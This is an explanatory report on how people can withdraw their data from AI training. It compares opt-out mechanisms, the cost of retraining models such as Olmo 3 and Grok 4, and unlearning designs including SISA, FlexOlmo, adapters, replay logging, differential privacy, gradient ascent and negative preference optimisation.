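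A company that promises to keep someone's data out of future training has not promised that future models will be free of its influence. Companies replace their models often, so defenders of prospective exclusion can argue that the old influence will disappear from use within a year or two, but some of it can carry over into new models. A developer may build a new model by training an old one further, so the new weights start from ones her chats helped to set. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, and Meta lists such synthetic data among its regular sources. The influence of 200 chats that reaches a new model in these ways is probably very faint. A company could promise models free of that influence if it trained from scratch on clean data, or if it used a design such as FlexOlmo, which keeps each contributor's data in a removable part of the model.

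### Opting out of scraped data

People whose words a crawler has collected from the web have no setting to turn off training. Instead, a website's owner usually opts out by naming a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, in the site's robots.txt file and telling it to stay away from the whole site. The file does not block the crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. It covers only one web address, so a crawler can still collect a copy of the same article from another site. It also does not cover pages that a crawler collected before the owner changed the file.

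That last gap is large because most owners began to refuse only after their material had been collected. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined C4, a popular training dataset that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl. They found that in one year, from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5% of its text and more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources. Anyone who already had C4 could still train on all of it.

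A contract may also override an opt-out signal such as robots.txt. In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts that would have let it use content from the websites businesses connect to their accounts. After complaints it removed the word "train" from the list of uses, but Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, quotes a Nieman Lab report in which legal experts warned that the terms might still supersede robots.txt. On 5 November, Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reported that Meta had delayed the new terms indefinitely. However, Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, notes that the ad terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

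Individual programmers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack, a public dataset of openly licensed computer code. BigCode, a research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the dataset in 2022 with a search tool called "Am I in The Stack". A programmer enters a GitHub username, sees which of their projects the dataset contains, and files a request to remove them. BigCode then leaves those projects out of the next version. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to update to the latest usable version, so removals are supposed to reach other people's copies too.

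Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode announced the run and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, a tiny number for a dataset drawn from millions of projects. This may mean that few programmers objected, or that few heard about the process. Unlike the chatbot companies' settings, the process let programmers search the data and gave them a deadline before training. But requests filed after the deadline came too late for StarCoder2, and the duty to update applies to copies of the dataset, not to models already trained on it.

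The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model with public weights, applied opt-outs retroactively. The team, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, took websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and applied them to web crawls going back to 2013. If a site had started blocking AI crawlers in 2024, they removed its pages from the older crawls too, although the owner had permitted collection when those crawls were made. This removed roughly 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

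Leaving out this material seems to have done little harm to the model's general knowledge. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 1.5 billion weights with and without material from sites that had opted out. Excluding it made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers' material reduced knowledge of specialised fields such as biomedicine. Larger models might lose more, since they can learn more of the rare material.

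Apertus comes closest to applying a change of mind to data already collected. But it follows the site owner's choice, and a site that changed its file in February 2025 missed the cut-off. For personal data, the developers planned to update an output filter to cover later deletion requests, and advised anyone running the model to download the current filter every six months. Because the weights are public, the filter protects people only where the operator installs it.

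## What would it cost to retrain a model without the withdrawn data?

An output filter like the one for Apertus doesn't change the model's weights. The surest way to remove the 200 chats from the May model is to retrain it without them. Retraining would cost roughly $2.75 million for a medium-sized open model and about half a billion dollars for the largest training run with a public estimate.

### Why retraining is the standard

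A procedure counts as exact unlearning if its results have the same probability distribution as the results of retraining on the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should be kept for methods that aim at this. If D is all the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, the condition is:

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

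The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so there is no single correct model. Xu and colleagues point out that matching answers to a list of test prompts isn't enough, since two models could still differ on other prompts.

Approximate unlearning allows the results to differ from those of retraining, within a limit. In one common version, the probability that unlearning produces a result in any set of outcomes can be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

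The retrained reference is a sensible standard because it is the model the company would have had if the user had said no in March. That model could still answer many questions about what she discussed. For instance, it could explain the symptoms of her sister's illness, because it would have learned them from medical texts. A model that refuses every question about the illness is therefore further from the standard than one that answers them.

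The standard can also require more than blocking the model's answers. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked maths solutions without permission. If the developer only blocked the original questions, the model would keep any general reasoning skill it had gained from the solutions. Retraining without the solutions would remove that skill, unless the remaining data also taught it.

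### The bill for one open model

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the usual rule of thumb for the amount of computation in a training run, which the 2026 paper states as:

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and T is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

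Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document an open model in enough detail to try this out. The larger version has 32 billion weights, and the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the Olmo team achieved about 41% of that. At that rate, the run should take about 723,000 chip-hours and cost $1.45 million at $2 an hour.

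*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports a higher measured figure for this stage, about 1.05 million chip-hours. The rule leaves out some of the computation and assumes that the run never crashes, so its estimate is better treated as a lower limit. From the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, the team needed 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at the same price. Post-training took about nine of those days.

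How much of this the company must repeat depends on when the chats entered training. If it used them only in the last post-training stages, it could restart from a copy of the weights saved before then. For Olmo's 32B reasoning model, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took 96,561 chip-hours, or about $193,000. But if the 200 chats were scattered at random through pre-training, the first would appear, on average, half a percent of the way in, so restarting from a copy saved before that point would spare the company almost none of the work.

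### Smaller and larger models

Training costs vary widely between models. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with two billion weights, trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the full training of the open model EngGPT2 at about €500,000.

The companies behind the most capable models rarely publish accounts like these, so the figures for those models are outside estimates. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train.

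| Model | Chip-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 22,500 (consumer cards) | Under $5,090 |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | €500,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or some 470 times Olmo's pre-training. Newer models may well have cost more, since the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In an older forecast, Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data to July 2026, still puts public estimates for the largest runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

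These sums are small relative to the budgets of leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026, including infrastructure, was almost $10 billion. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would equal four or five days of that spending. A company of that size could retrain a model once for a serious reason, but not every time a user changes her mind.

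Retraining is also much cheaper than developing the model was. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 10–23% of research computing budgets at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Exact unlearning keeps the training recipe fixed, so the company can reuse the results of those experiments.

### What the chip-hours leave out

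Some of the experiments may still need repeating. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the best post-training settings depend on the base model, and that they had to find these settings by trial. In one stage they tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Dropping 200 chats would probably not change the best settings, but the company would have to check.

Post-training is also becoming more expensive. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers and the software rewards the good ones. Because the model has to generate the text as well as learn from it, the rule of thumb rises from 6 operations per weight per token to 8 or 10. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Olmo's modest post-training cost may therefore be a poor guide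 to the cost for the largest models.

The retrained model can behave differently from the old one in ways unrelated to the user's chats. The company can't assume that it will refuse dangerous requests as reliably as the May model did, so it has to repeat the safety tests. Businesses that built products on the May model may also need to retest them. The price of chip-hours doesn't include any of this work. It also excludes salaries, which made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model in Epoch's older study.

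Retraining also has an environmental impact, which CNIL considers when it assesses whether retraining is proportionate. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to 150,000 tons of CO₂.

### One retrain for many requests

A company that retrains after every request has to repeat the full training run each time. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) includes a small example, in which an image classifier received eight requests to delete 1,000 pictures each. Retraining after each request took 9,854 seconds in total, or about 20 minutes per request. Retraining once, after the eighth request, would have taken about an eighth of the time.

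For a language model, suppose that one retrain costs C and takes D days, that r requests arrive each day, and that the company starts a retrain every T days. Then:

cost per request = C / (r × T)

average wait = T / 2 + D

The table applies this to Olmo's $2.75 million and 56 days, with an invented rate of ten requests a day.

| A retrain starts every | Cost per request | Average wait | Longest wait | Compute bill per year |
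|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $9,200 | 71 days | 86 days | $33 million |
| 90 days | $3,100 | 101 days | 146 days | $11 million |
| 365 days | $750 | 239 days | 421 days | $2.75 million |

Moving from monthly to yearly retraining cuts the cost per request by more than 90%, but the average person waits over three times as long. The monthly schedule also requires a second set of chips, because each retrain is still running when the next one starts. But it is the only one of the three schedules that finishes within the GDPR's three-month maximum for answering a request. Under all three, the old model stays in use while people wait, unless the company withdraws it.

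Retraining once for many withdrawals lowers the cost per person. If 100,000 people withdrew in a year, one retrain at Grok 4's price would cost $4,900 per person. *SoK* (2026) also describes saving money by splitting the training data among several smaller models, so that a deletion affects only one of them, but this has to be arranged before training.

Leaving out her chats is cheapest when the company is about to train a new model from scratch anyway. It then only has to drop the records from the dataset, which costs almost nothing.

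### Do new models solve the problem?

This suggests the company could easily answer the June message by saying that it will soon replace the May model and that the next one won't include her chats. That answer is good if the company trains the next model from random starting weights, on data that neither includes the chats nor derives from them. The new model won't be the retrained reference for the May model, since the recipe will have changed, but her chats won't have influenced it.

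A new version number doesn't mean a model was retrained from scratch. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run from the existing weights for another 21 days on 224 chips, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. This used about 8% as many chip-hours as the original training. Denain and Wu raise the possibility that some companies have also sold unreleased models made by training the weights of their public models a little further.

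Further training can make a model forget what it has memorised. By the end of training in the *Hubble* experiments, models had forgotten texts that appeared only early on. But forgetting the wording of a chat is a weaker result than exact unlearning, and a short extra run like Olmo's leaves less time for forgetting.

Withdrawn data can also influence a model with entirely new weights through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorised text passes from teacher to student. They trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to imitate its predictions on the same passages. For comparison, they trained another model of the student's size on the passages without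 a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly.

The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. When the researchers trained a student on text the teacher generated, instead of on its probabilities, the number rose to 50. Even 50 is low, given that the students worked with those same passages.

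In the experiment closest to a withdrawal, the researchers removed the 706 passages that the first student had memorised, then distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had been trained on all of them. The number of memorised passages fell to four. So deleting records before distillation seems to greatly reduce what the student memorises, even when the teacher isn't retrained.

Translation models give a less comforting result. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on a teacher's translations instead of the originals. The students memorised more of the original data than models of the same size trained on it directly, by 3.4% for exact matches and 57% on a measure of how much could be extracted. A translation model has less freedom in what it writes than a chatbot, which may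 explain part of the difference. In both studies, the teacher also responded to its own training material. A company that had deleted the user's chats would not be feeding them to the May model, so the model would have fewer chances to reproduce her wording.

Developers also use older models to write training data on a large scale. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic dataset. Its makers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce examples, trained helper models on them, and had the helpers generate the final text. They trained four models on the dataset and released it, noting that the generation cost per model falls each time someone reuses it. But reuse can also spread any influence the data carries to models whose developers have never heard of the original withdrawal request.

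The transfer can happen against a company's wishes. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give this little weight because the model could have learned it from AI-written text on the web.

The evidence on inheritance is mostly reassuring for the user's privacy, since little exact wording seems to survive when a company deletes the records first. It is less reassuring if she wanted her contribution gone. Exact unlearning is judged against a model retrained without any contact with her chats, so a developer can't claim it for a successor that learned from the May model, however faint the connection. To make that claim, the developer would also have to retrain the May model without her chats and regenerate the synthetic data, which the cost estimates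 above do not include.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Retraining achieves least when the developer has published the weights. The developer can replace the file on its own site, but it cannot control copies on other people's computers or models that others have built from them. Xu and colleagues distinguish between everything a removal request covers and the part the operator can change or inspect. A request may cover a downloaded copy that the operator can neither change nor inspect, and the owner's promise to delete that copy does not prove it was deleted.

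Olmo 3 is an extreme case of openness because its team published the training data and intermediate weights along with the finished models. This makes its costs unusually easy to estimate. But if someone withdrew a document today, a $2.75 million retrain would remove it only from the new version, not from copies people had already downloaded. The developer of an open model could set a deadline for withdrawals before training, as BigCode did for StarCoder2, but that would not help a user who changes her mind a month after the release.

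## Can a model be built so that data can be taken out later?

A model can be built so that data can be taken out later if the developer prepares before training and knows which data people may withdraw. Such designs confine the influence of that data to one part of the model, which the developer can then delete or retrain. They suit an organisation that contributes a whole dataset much better than a person whose words are scattered through a web crawl. A developer who did not prepare must retrain the whole model or edit the finished weights. None of the editing methods reviewed in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) matches retraining without the data.

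Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that in their method, the algorithm learns from a small number of sums computed from the training data, rather than from the data directly. A simple spam filter, for example, might store only how often each word appears in spam and in other mail. To forget one email, its operator subtracts that email's words from the counts, which leaves the filter exactly as it would have been if it had never been trained on that email.

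This method doesn't work for neural networks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that it requires the algorithm's queries to the data to be fixed in advance, whereas each step in training a neural network depends on all the steps before it. Ginart and colleagues formally defined data deletion in 2019 and showed how to do it efficiently for k-means, which sorts data into groups, but it was unclear whether their approach would extend to other kinds of model.

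### Splitting the training data

Bourtoule and colleagues gave up on subtracting a record and looked for a way to retrain less. Their design is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
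3. It divides each shard into slices. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
4. When the system is in use, every model makes a prediction, and the software takes the majority's answer or averages their probabilities.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, then retrains that shard's model from the copy saved before the slice was added. The other models never saw the record, so this is exact unlearning when compared with a SISA system trained without it. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a cleverhans blog post about the method, gives the example of a million records split into ten shards, where a deletion means retraining on 99,999 records instead of 999,999. Slicing reduces the remaining work by up to a third on average, because some of the saved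 copies are still usable.

The saving shrinks quickly when many people ask. Suppose the developer handles K deletions together, and each is equally likely to fall in any of S shards. One deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

The table applies this to 20 shards and adds the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues reported with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

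| Deletions | Shards to retrain | Speed-up from sharding alone | Reported speed-up, with slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20× | – |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0× | 4.63× (shopping records) |
| 18 | 60% | 1.7× | 2.45× (photos of house numbers) |
| 39 | 86% | 1.2× | 1.36× (ImageNet photographs) |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1× | – |

SISA saved less time on harder tasks in the reported experiments, but the number of deletions also rose from one experiment to the next, and the formula suggests that this explains most of the decline. The researchers put the limit at about three deletions per shard, beyond which SISA is no faster than retraining everything.

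Accuracy falls more on harder tasks, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The loss was under two percentage points on the two simpler tasks, but on ImageNet the correct label was among the system's top five guesses 19.45 points less often. Starting from a model already trained on public images greatly reduced the loss. In one such test, with ten shards, the same measure fell by less than one point.

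If the company scattered the 200 chats in the running example across shards at random, SISA would not help, since a single withdrawal would affect practically every shard. The company could avoid this by putting all of a user's chats in the same shard, but it would need to know whose chats they were when it divided the data and still be able to find them in June. Even then, at the ten requests a day assumed earlier for retraining, 50 withdrawals would arrive in five days.

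A company can also group the data of people who are most likely to withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for three countries with different deletion rates, putting the data most likely to be deleted in smaller shards. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that such grouping could make predictions less fair, since the people a model treats badly may be among the most likely to withdraw.

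The design looks unattractive for a large language model. Splitting Olmo 3's pre-training data into 20 shards would leave each model with 275 billion tokens instead of 5.5 trillion, and the company would have to run all 20 models to produce each answer. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues note in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) that if deletions hit the first slice of every shard, the company has to retrain the whole system from scratch.

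### FlexOlmo: one removable part per owner

FlexOlmo, a language model from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives every contributor the same public base to build on, so nobody has to train a model to handle English from a twentieth of the data. The paper *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which of them process each token.

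The team first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy of this model, freezes it, and adds a second expert that starts out identical to the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, using 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. The owners can contribute their trained experts without having to share their data.

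The router's entry for an expert is a row of numbers, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. For a token with internal representation x, the router multiplies x by each row to get a score for each expert, and the layer's output is:

y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, r(x)ᵢ is its score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights. The sum covers only the highest-scoring experts, four out of eight in the full model. The developer merges the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their router rows. The developer can then remove an owner's data without further training by deleting that owner's expert and router row.

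Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Public model only | With all seven added experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 31 tasks | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
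| Poetry | 47.8 | 62.2 |

The paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41%, but the averages in the table imply about 24%. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, said that owners could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning when the model is in use (Ai2, 2025). The news test fits his claim, but the model would lose more if an owner withdrew the data behind most of its mathematical ability.

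Keeping the experts separate moderately lowers performance. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together, using twice the computation, averaged 51.5. When the ordinary model used the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic version, in which no owner's expert ever has contact with another owner's data. The best scores come from an optional last step that adjusts all the router rows together, using public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. After that step, the remaining rows may still slightly reflect the removed expert. For exact removal, a developer would need to repeat the step without the departed owner or skip it. Skipping it lowered the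 average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

The data can also leak while its expert is in use. When given the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, the full model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen them. Because Ai2 has published the weights, anyone who downloaded an expert can keep using it after its owner withdraws it.

### Who can leave

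FlexOlmo suits a publisher that contributes its archive and wants it removed when a licence expires. It doesn't help someone whose forum posts are in the public web text, because the base model was trained on those posts and every expert depends on the base. Removing the posts exactly would mean retraining the base and then all seven experts. Training the base took 512 chips three days, or about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

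The chatbot user falls between these cases. Her company could train one expert on everyone's chats, but in June it would have to either delete that expert, losing the contributions of every user who still consents, or retrain it without her 200 chats. Retraining one expert on 50 billion tokens takes far less computation than retraining the whole model, but still too much to repeat for each person who asks.

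*FlexMoRE* (2026) compresses FlexOlmo's experts into low-rank form, which stores each expert's difference from the public expert as a product of much smaller tables of numbers. The compressed model performed as well or better on most benchmarks and used a third of the memory. Smaller experts make it easier to serve more data owners, but building one for every chatbot user would still be a very different undertaking.

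*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method for building removable modules into a model during a single pre-training run. GRAM is meant to keep dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from users who don't need it, but it is also relevant to withdrawal. When the model trains on virology papers, the software switches on a small virology module and directs what the model learns mainly into it. Switching the module off later removes most of that knowledge.

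The researchers first tested this on children's stories sorted by topic. With one topic's module switched off, the model predicted that topic's stories about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. The equivalent figure for a model that had never seen those stories was 65%, because other children's stories use much of the same language. The method's results stayed close to those of models trained without the removed data as the researchers scaled it up from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

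GRAM only approximates a model retrained without the removable data. That data also updated the shared weights 30% of the time in the story experiment and half the time in the main experiment, which covered virology and other technical subjects. Switching off the module leaves that influence in place. The researchers tested at most 20 removable topics, which the developer had to label in advance. A separate label for each person's writing would be impractical for millions of people.

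### Adapters and retrieval stores

A company can also keep consented data out of the main model by training an adapter on it instead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + XᵀY, where X and Y contain far fewer numbers than W. If the May model's base had been trained without user chats and an adapter had been trained on them, the company could switch off the adapter in June and retrain only the adapter.

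Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combine adapters with SISA's slices. They train one layer's adapter on the first slice of data, the next layer's on the first two slices, and so on. To delete a record in the third slice, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, and the model keeps running with the first two. A deletion from the first slice would leave no usable adapters, so they train several copies with the slices in different orders. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights. The method covers only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, so it can't remove anything learned from the pre-training data.

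Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) come closer to removing individual people's data in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model for each user or task, record how its weights changed, and add all the changes to the base. One person's change can then be subtracted exactly, because every copy starts from the same base and learns nothing from the others.

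They merged up to 2,500 copies of models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and removal took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods. Adding so many changes together blurs them, so the system stores a mask for each user that selects which of the combined changes to apply to that person's requests. A mask needs only one bit per weight, but 2,500 of them take up as much space as 78 copies of the model.

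The procedure is also awkward because the company has to train on a user's data one last time after she withdraws consent. To save space, the company discards the individual changes after merging them, so it must repeat the training on identical hardware and software to work out what to subtract. It therefore has to keep her chats until she asks for their deletion.

A company can avoid training on the data by keeping it in a retrieval store, a searchable database of documents. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. To withdraw a document, the company deletes it from the database. Xu and colleagues warn that the company must also deal with anything derived from the document, such as a summary, and anything that could restore it, such as a backup.

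This works well for facts and reference material, such as a hospital's guidelines or a newspaper's archive. It is less useful for what the company probably wanted to learn from the user's chats, such as how people phrase questions and what makes an answer helpful. A model can't easily look up that kind of skill one passage at a time.

### Replaying the training run

Another option is to leave the model's design alone and record its training in enough detail to repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logs the records used at each training step, their order, the random seed and the learning rate, and saves copies of the weights along the way. After a deletion request, the software returns to the last copy saved before any of the deleted records were used, then repeats the rest of the run with blank entries in their place.

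When the method deleted a random 5% of the records from a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched its target down to the last bit. The target was a separate run from the same starting point with the same records blanked out, which is a narrower standard than the retrained reference. Each experiment used a single chip and covered only additional training of existing models, so nothing from the original pre-training could be removed.

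Replay is precise but saves little time. If m deleted records lie at random points in a run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and only the stretch before the first deleted record can stay. The expected share to repeat is therefore about:

m / (m + 1)

On average, the share of training that must be replayed is 50% for one record, 95% for 20, and 99.5% for the user's 200 chats. In the experiment with a 2.8-billion-weight model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

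A company could improve these odds by training on consented chats last, so that a withdrawal affects only the end of the run. But the *Hubble* models memorized the texts from the end of training best, so this order could also make her chats easier to extract until they are removed. The log is also a privacy problem because it lists an identifier for every record. Abdullah X notes that keeping an identifier that reveals a person's identity may conflict with the deletion policy.

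### Limiting influence in advance

With differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one record can affect the model, whether or not anyone later asks for its removal. The condition has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning, but it compares training with a record to training without it. Neither may make any set of outcomes more than e^ε times as probable as the other does. The developer makes this promise before training and for every record. The usual method caps how far each record can push the weights in a single training step and then adds random noise. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

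The protection covers people who never think to ask for it, and nobody has to find their records. But it does not carry out a withdrawal. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that deletion would require setting ε to 0, so that a record has no influence at all, and a model trained that way could not learn from its data. A poster by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues adds that the guarantee is only probabilistic.

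The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the developer protects each chat separately with ε = 0.1, the limit for a person's 200 chats together is e²⁰, a factor of nearly 500 million, which is no useful protection. The developer would have to treat everything a person contributes as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε and, again, knowing which chats belong to whom.

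With strong differential privacy, the company could fairly tell the user that its model would be almost the same if she had never agreed. That would address a worry about exposure, but not an objection to having contributed at all. It would also put little limit on the combined influence of 100,000 people who all withdrew. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for FlexOlmo data owners whose data is sensitive. These owners would have some protection while their expert is in use and could still remove the expert later.

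## How do unlearning methods change a trained model?

Most unlearning methods give the finished model a short round of extra training. This makes the model worse at predicting the withdrawn text and is meant to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. Developers can use these methods on models that weren't designed for data removal, and the computation may cost a few dollars, while retraining costs millions. But for large language models, none of these methods comes with a proof that the data's influence is gone.

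### What counts as close enough

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to bring it close to the retrained reference, and ε and δ set how close. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R the one that retraining produces. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Suppose S contains every model that gives out the user's phone number when asked, and retraining produces such a model 1% of the time because the number also appears on an old web page. In their experiments for *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001. With those values, unlearning may produce such a model at most about 2.7% of the time. The second inequality sets a minimum of about 0.37%, so a procedure that never produced such a model would also fail,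 because its results would differ from those of retraining.

Unlearning can fail even when the weights end up numerically close to those of the reference model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simple model with one weight per training record, where a weight is zero unless its record was in the data. If an unlearning method shrinks a weight from 5 to 0.001, anyone who sees that weight still knows the record was in the data.

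For this definition, Yoon and colleagues also accept measures of distance that compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights, as long as the comparison is with a retrained model.

### Gradient ascent

Most methods train the model to lower a total made of two parts, which Xu and colleagues write roughly like this:

total = λ_f × forgetting term + λ_r × retaining term

The forgetting term falls as the model loses the withdrawn text. The retaining term rises if the model gets worse at other text, or if its predictions on that text drift from the original model's. The two λs set how much each part counts.

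Gradient ascent has the simplest forgetting term. It flips the sign of the ordinary training step, using w + η∇L(w) to increase the error on the withdrawn text. It does not retrace the original training steps in reverse, because training is cumulative.

Gradient ascent soon ruins the model when used alone. In a simple classifier, an ordinary training step raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer, so the steps shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so its steps are small while p is high (0.1 when p is 0.9) and grow as p falls (0.99 when p is 0.01). They don't stop by themselves once the model has unlearned the answer.

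Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved that in a simple setting the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, and their language models ended up writing gibberish. A developer can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

Maximising the error is also the wrong goal. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, asked three versions of a model which book by an invented author best showed the influence of the author's father, a radiologist. The original model named the book from its training data. A model retrained without that author produced a plausible but made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A collapsed model repeated the word "keen". Lu and colleagues gave higher scores to answers to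 which the original model assigned lower probability, which is roughly what gradient ascent rewards, and the collapsed model's answer scored highest.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from post-training. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the one people preferred and lowering that of the one they rejected. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the withdrawn text as a rejected answer and does without a preferred one. Let r be the probability the model now gives the text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The forgetting term is:

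(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a number the developer chooses. Unlike the term in gradient ascent, this one can't fall below zero. The resulting training step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by a damping weight:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

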